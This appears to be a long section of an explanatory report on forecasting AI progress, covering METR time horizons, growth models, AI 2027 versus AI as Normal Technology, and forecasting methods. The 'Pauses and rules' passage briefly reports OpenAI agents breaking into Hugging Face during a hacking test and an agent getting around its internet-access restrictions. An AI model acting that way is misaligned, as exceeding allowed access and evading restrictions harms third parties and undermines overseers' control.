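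People who use such models accept that limited energy and raw materials rule out infinite output, but they argue that growth could stay very high for some years before those limits take effect. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI reviewed the objections and judged explosive growth about as likely as not if AI becomes able to replace human labour broadly.

Many economists object that weak links would prevent this. Demirer and colleagues cite work by the economist Charles Jones and others, who show that completely automating some tasks raises output by only a limited amount if the remaining tasks are essential. In the software example, even infinite code raised output by only 26 per cent. A drug trial still takes years if doctors have to wait to see whether patients recover, no matter how many AI systems design drugs.

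Supporters reply that AI and robots may take over the remaining tasks too, and that people would move into whatever work was still limiting production. They also say that growth several times faster than today's would matter even if it never reached 30 per cent. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on AI being able to do the last few tasks, and the evidence from software shows how much those tasks matter. The world economy has also grown more slowly since the 1970s than it did in the 1960s, so recent history doesn't support the hyperbola. The model coherently describes what would follow if machines could do everything, but it can't be used to predict when, or whether, they will.

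### Pauses and rules

All these forecasts also depend on what companies and governments do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

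If growth resumes at its old rate after such a pause, every later milestone arrives late by the length of the pause. A lasting fall in the growth rate matters much more over time. The table assumes that the time horizon would otherwise double every four months.

| What happens | Growth over two years | Delay in reaching 64-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 64-fold | None |
| Three-month pause, then the old rate | 38-fold | 3 months |
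| Doubling time rises to five months | 28-fold | 6 months |
| Doubling time rises to eight months | 8-fold | 24 months |

The pauses of 2026 look like delays so far. A two-week pause would set progress back by about an eighth of one doubling, which is too little for METR to detect. The delay could be even smaller if researchers used the time to improve their methods, or if rivals carried on. The September pause could have a larger effect, but it can't be seen in METR's November results because they include models that OpenAI had finished before the pause. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers, which delays effects on the economy without necessarily slowing research.

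Recent laws have both added and delayed rules for AI. From January 2027, New York will require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. This may make them more careful, but it doesn't limit what they can build. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. That gives companies more time to spread such systems before the rules apply.

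A rule would change the trend itself if it capped the computing power developers could use or made each new model much more expensive to train. None of these measures does that. But a serious accident could quickly lead to such a rule, as the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole led to limits on CFCs. Forecasters should give that possibility some weight.

### AI as Normal Technology and AI 2027

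Two works published in April 2025 draw nearly opposite conclusions from the steps between AI's capabilities and its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that people can control the technology and that its effects depend on how institutions use it, not that it is unimportant.

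Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method, turning it into a product, getting people to use it, and reorganising work around it. Laboratories can speed up the first step, but the later ones depend on how quickly people and organisations adapt, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it on real patients, it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of important decisions, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

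*AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario in which AI surpasses people at everything within about three years. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks hardly matters in the scenario, because the most important user of AI is the company that makes it. In March 2027, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, roughly equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. The AI programmers help to build AI researchers, which build better ones, and by the end of the year these are superintelligent. AI can then build robots, persuade governments and get around most of the obstacles that slow other technologies.

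The scenario allows for bottlenecks. Its enormous workforce of AI programmers speeds up research only about fourfold, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and each extra programmer adds less. But in the scenario these bottlenecks ease as AI gets better at choosing which experiments to run. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because they think many limits on progress come from the world rather than from a lack of intelligence, and that AI systems will still need real-world experience to improve at many tasks.

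The evidence on jobs and software releases doesn't show which side is right. In a joint article in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it becomes far more capable than it is now, and that it would stop being normal if a system that could do nearly everything people do arrived and spread soon. Both sides would therefore expect few radiologists to lose their jobs in 2026.

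The software company that He and colleagues studied is more informative than a hospital because it more closely resembles an AI laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict its slow gains and its queue for reviews. But the company got around the queue within months by reducing human review, as *AI 2027* warns a company in a hurry will do. This also counts against the expectation that people will watch AI's work closely, at least where nothing obviously goes wrong.

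The speed of AI research would be a better test. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. If that figure stays near two while AI keeps getting better at programming, bottlenecks are still limiting research, and *AI as Normal Technology* will look like the better guide. If it rises to four or more, slow adoption in the rest of the economy will offer little reassurance.

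## What can forecasters do instead of extending one curve?

A power company deciding what to build can't wait to find out whether *AI 2027* or *AI as Normal Technology* is the better guide. A single curve would make it bet on one of them. It would do better with a forecast that lists several outcomes, gives each a probability and names the signs that would show which one is coming. Seven steps lead to such a forecast:

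1. Find the drivers of the trend and forecast each one separately.
2. Fit several curves and work out when they part.
3. Backtest the method.
4. Widen the error range the further ahead the forecast looks.
5. Allow for a break in the trend, in either direction.
6. Describe conditional scenarios, with observable signs for each.
7. Update often and keep score.

AI remains hard to forecast even with these steps. For METR's 50 per cent time horizon at the end of 2027, they give a middle forecast of about 480 hours and an 80 per cent range of 60 to 34,000 hours. The range is wide mostly because forecasters don't know whether the growth rate will change.

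### Drivers and curves

The worked example starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours when it came out in February 2026. The end of 2027 is 694 days later. METR's three doubling times give these forecasts:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 694 days | Horizon at the end of 2027 | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 7.8 | 2,700 hours | 67 |
| 131 days | 5.3 | 475 hours | 12 |
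| 197 days | 3.5 | 140 hours | 3.5 |

The forecasts start at the same value, but by the end the highest is 19 times the lowest. The fastest and slowest are a factor of two apart by mid-July 2026, and the two fastest are that far apart by about 10 November. METR's estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, so a measurement before those dates could hardly show which rate was right.

Forecasters can look at what drives a trend to see what might change its rate. Suppose the horizon doubles three times a year, with half of that growth from more computing power and half from better methods. If the contribution from computing halves at the start of 2027, the horizon doubles only 2.25 times that year and reaches about 370 hours by the end of it, instead of 620. The even split is a guess, but the exercise is useful because forecasters can look up orders for chips and power stations, which a curve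 fitted to test results leaves out.

Forecasts based on drivers can also mistime a change. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but it still hadn't come by late 2026.

Forecasters can use more than one method. The National Research Council cites the forecaster John Vanston, who distinguished five views of the future, including extending the past and relying on expert judgement, and advised looking at a problem from at least two of them. In a 2001 review of 30 comparisons, Armstrong found that averaging several forecasts cut the error by about 12 per cent, a modest gain for very little effort.

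### A test on past data

Backtesting matters because a formula can fit past data well and still forecast badly, as did the combined cost formula that Nagy and colleagues dropped. METR's series is short, but it allows a rough backtest of a simple rule: take the average growth rate since GPT-4 and extend it from the latest model.

In February 2025, the latest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of one hour. The rule would have forecast 4 hours for February 2026, but the result was 12. In August 2025, it would have forecast about 23 hours for September 2026, but the result was about 40. The forecasts were too low by factors of 3 and 1.8, which shows how large an error to expect after only a year. The two tests overlap and cover the same acceleration, however, so the next forecast could be too high.

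Errors in the growth rate make a forecast worse over time. If a forecaster expects the horizon to double three times a year, but the true growth rate is 20 per cent higher, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.2 after six months, 2.2 by the end of 2027 and 8 after five years. An error in the starting value puts the forecast off by the same factor throughout. The error model for technology costs is similar but adds a term for yearly shocks.

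People tend to make their ranges too narrow even when they know this. On 14 January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50 per cent horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her middle forecast was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and she added a little in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered this forecast much too conservative, and by September the best models were near the top of her range. Results should fall outside such a range two times in five, so this one alone doesn't show that her range was too narrow. It is more worrying that, as her title indicates, she had underestimated AI capabilities before.

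### Lindy's rule

In his May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested Lindy's rule as a default for trends that nobody understands. Under this rule, forecasters expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He illustrates it with a geyser that has a sign showing the time since its last eruption. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if the sign shows 100,000 years, but quite likely if it shows ten minutes.

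The formula takes three steps:

1. Suppose a trend has lasted T years and will last L years in all. If we come across it at a random moment, the fraction T/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
2. The trend lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which means that T/L is at most T/(T + t).
3. The chance of that is T/(T + t).

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is seven years. The chance that the trend lasts another two years is 7/9, or 78 per cent, which leaves a 22 per cent chance of a break.

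Alexander also writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. Under the formula, a seven-year-old trend has a 50 per cent chance of lasting at least another seven years and a 1 per cent chance of lasting at least another 693. The average is infinite because the probability falls too slowly as the duration grows. Alexander does use the median when he discusses the geyser.

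The rule misleads when we know more than the trend's age. For example, it gives an 80-year-old an even chance of living to 160. It also assumes that we observe a trend at a random moment, but people often notice a trend when it is most dramatic, which may be close to its end. Finally, the rule ignores what continuing the trend would require. Seven more years of doubling every four months would mean 21 doublings, taking the horizon from 12 hours to 25 million hours, or more than 12,000 working years for one task. Alexander prefers to understand the process and recommends the rule only when that understanding is missing.

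The estimate also depends on the choice of T. Alexander measures T from the last time a trend changed shape, and METR's trend sped up in 2024. In February 2026, T was therefore about two years, and the chance of some change before the end of 2027 was about 50 per cent rather than 22 per cent. The rule doesn't predict the direction of the change, so the 50 per cent includes the chance that growth speeds up.

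### The forecast as a distribution

This table puts the pieces together. Half of the probability goes to the recent trend, in its two versions, and half to a change.

| What happens | Chance | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 131-day doubling, then growth stops at the end of 2026 | 20% | 70 hours |
| Growth returns to 197-day doubling | 15% | 140 hours |
| 131-day doubling continues | 30% | 475 hours |
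| 89-day doubling continues | 20% | 2,700 hours |
| 89-day doubling, then twice as fast from the start of 2027 | 15% | 46,000 hours |

Lindy's rule suggests both the even split between change and no change and the 20 per cent chance of a complete stop. The other chances are judgements. In the last row, the whole field speeds up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has.

Each row is also uncertain, so suppose there is a two-in-three chance that the result falls within a factor of two of the figure shown. Adding up the rows then gives the whole distribution:

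| Chance that the horizon is lower | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60 hours |
| 25% | 130 hours |
| 50% | 480 hours |
| 75% | 2,700 hours |
| 90% | 34,000 hours |

The median is almost the same as the plain 131-day forecast, but the distribution also shows how likely other outcomes are. It gives about a 70 per cent chance that the horizon exceeds a working month, a 30 per cent chance that it exceeds a working year, and a 5 per cent chance that it is still under 40 hours.

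Critics can also change one assumption and see the effect. Someone who puts more trust in METR's report on Anthropic might raise the last row from 15 to 30 per cent, taking five points from each of the first three rows. The median then rises to about 1,200 hours, and the chance of exceeding a working year rises to 44 per cent.

### Scenarios and their signs

A scenario describes one possible future in detail, and each added detail makes it less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before, the whole story has an 11 per cent chance. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more likely. At a forecasting conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professionals how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group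 how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, even though the first group's question covered a break for any reason, including an invasion.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, acknowledges this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He thinks working through specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones, is still worthwhile because vague claims are more often true but less useful. Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* (2025) as its central forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median dates were somewhat later.

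Forecasters can make a scenario testable by including signs that should appear along the way. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, does this for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. It defines the prediction precisely enough to prove it right or wrong, sets out what would have to happen beforehand, and puts the chance of it coming true at about 6 per cent.

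The signs for the worked example could look like this. The horizons start from the roughly 40 hours that METR reported for models of September 2026.

| Scenario | Sign by mid-2027 | Horizon in mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stops | Spending on data centres falls, or a law caps training | 75 hours |
| Slower growth | OpenAI's agents still complete only about 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks | 115 hours |
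| Recent growth | That share keeps rising as it did in 2026 | 195–415 hours |
| Faster growth | METR finds a threefold speed-up, and at more than one company | 1,700 hours |

With a factor-of-two error, METR's reading could not tell neighbouring rows apart, so the other signs matter. Some of them depend on data that AI developers can currently choose whether to release. OpenAI argues that the law should require developers to track and publish such indicators.

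### The record of expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Both groups have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6 per cent chance (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025.

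Forecasters can score such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0. The experts score 0.84 here and the superforecasters 0.95, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. One surprise is weak evidence, but both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks in the same period.

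The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel made similar errors. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where earlier models had solved one each.

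*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's forecast of METR's 80 per cent horizon. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every four months would have given about 6 hours by December, so the experts had in effect predicted a slowdown. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

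Forecasters sometimes predict too much progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a separate survey in which forecasters expected higher benchmark scores than AI achieved that year. They predicted a top score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model reached 81. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue, predicting about half of what the companies earned. Raising every forecast to correct for past pessimism would have made the benchmark predictions worse.

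A panel's median also leaves out how much the experts disagree and how uncertain each one is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' answers came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The wording of a question can also lead to mistakes. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report because it had misdescribed a question about how the panel itself would later judge AI progress.

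On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, the median date for general AI was roughly fifty years away in 2020. By the end of 2024, it was about 2031. Nobody can check how accurate these forecasts are yet, but the drift in one direction is a bad sign. Forecasters who expect next year's news to make their date earlier should move it earlier now, so a good median ought to move in both directions over time. The drift could still be partly chance, because many of the forecasters were reacting to the same few events, such as the release of ChatGPT.

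### How AI 2027 has scored

Scenario writers rarely grade their own forecasts, but the AI Futures Project has done so for *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numbers with events, estimates how fast the world is moving relative to the scenario, and stretches the remaining dates to match. It found that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

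The scenario appeared in April 2025 and puts the take-off of AI researchers at the start of 2027, 21 months later. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives 32 months, which moves the take-off to the end of 2027. The 65 per cent is an average across categories of predictions. The median of the individual predictions was 84 per cent, which would put the take-off in May 2027. The group preferred the lower figure because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. That is a sensible reason, but the choice delays the forecast take-off by seven months.

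The predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best model scored 74.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, below the 85 per cent predicted in the scenario. The 80 per cent time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's model, but 0.66 times the pace shown in its published graph, which contained an error.

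Other graders reached different results. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from late 2025, judged progress to be only about a month behind the scenario. Naam compares the scenario with the tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google, and finds it more than a hundred times too optimistic. A hundredfold gap is nearly seven doublings, or more than two years at the recent pace. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project had raised its own grade to between 70 and 90 per cent by August 2026. By then it had also dropped some earlier predictions from the evaluation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly. A grade is more convincing when the grader fixes the list of predictions and their weights at the start.

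### Models and their hidden guesses

The AI Futures Project also runs a detailed model of AI research, and its forecasts have moved a great deal. They got later during 2025. Then, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Unlike Metaculus's median, these forecasts have moved both later and earlier, and the group gives reasons for each change.

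Frequent revision is a good habit. In a large forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues later found that the most accurate people tended to update often and in small steps. But a model's dates are only as good as the numbers someone feeds in. One of the group's simple models assumes that the speed-up AI gives programmers, minus one, grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo guessed that the speed-up was twofold, that the quantity doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a speed-up of twenty:

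1. The quantity has to grow from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19.
2. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 doublings.
3. At five months each, the automated coder arrives after 21 months, in May 2028.

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey. With that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the model gives a date of May 2027. With a starting speed-up of 1.04, the lowest estimate from a METR study and roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, and the other guesses unchanged, it gives 2030. The model shows how the inputs lead to a date, but the date shifts by about three years depending on how much AI helps programmers today, which nobody has measured well.

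Kokotajlo was struck that this method agreed with two others, based on time horizons and revenue. But one person had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group admits it may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed its views.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even under their most aggressive set of assumptions. The forecasters all now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human researchers, if nobody deliberately slows development. To get a date from the model, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. The median date in those was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

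Discarding runs that contradict the evidence is a standard and reasonable way to update a model. But so few runs survived that the new date depends on extreme settings of a model that had just failed, and the group hasn't worked out why it failed. The evidence is also less certain than the 1.7 figure suggests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR measured 1.9-fold growth, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, and warned that the earlier growth it used for comparison may have been unusually slow. The low end of METR's plausible range is a 1.3-fold speed-up. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that, its contribution is about 1.24-fold, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi.

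Others have changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic objects that the published report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who now works at METR, calls for far more and better evidence. FRI's median expert, asked in the spring, expected general AI in 2050. Definitions explain part of that gap, since FRI's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and sets a limit on cost. But Lifland's group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, so definitions don't explain most of the disagreement.

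If the worked example starts from the new reading of 40 hours in September 2026, the three doubling times give 1,700, 520 and 220 hours at the end of 2027. The highest forecast is now 8 times the lowest instead of 19 times, mainly because there is less time left. The new reading is weak evidence about which rate is right, because extending the three rates from Opus 4.6 gave 62, 37 and 25 hours for September, all within a factor of two of 40.

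### Dating an invention

None of these methods can predict when someone will have a new idea. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Extending a curve of earlier discoveries would not have predicted that date. A forecaster in 2023 could have expected some new way to improve language models, but could not have predicted when the first reasoning model would appear.

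Past cases can at least suggest how often such things happen. The National Research Council describes a procedure by Kesten Green and Armstrong in which at least five experts list similar situations from the past and rate how similar they are. An organiser then turns the ratings into a forecast using a rule fixed beforehand, so nobody can pick the analogy they like best. This could improve the estimates of 15 and 20 per cent in the worked example, though it would still give a probability rather than a date.

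Planners therefore need decisions that work for more than one date. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than AI may allow, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. A power company can secure land and apply for grid connections now, which is fairly cheap, and order turbines only when it sees signs of fast growth. The National Research Council would judge the forecast by whether the company's decision turns out better than the one it would have made without the forecast.
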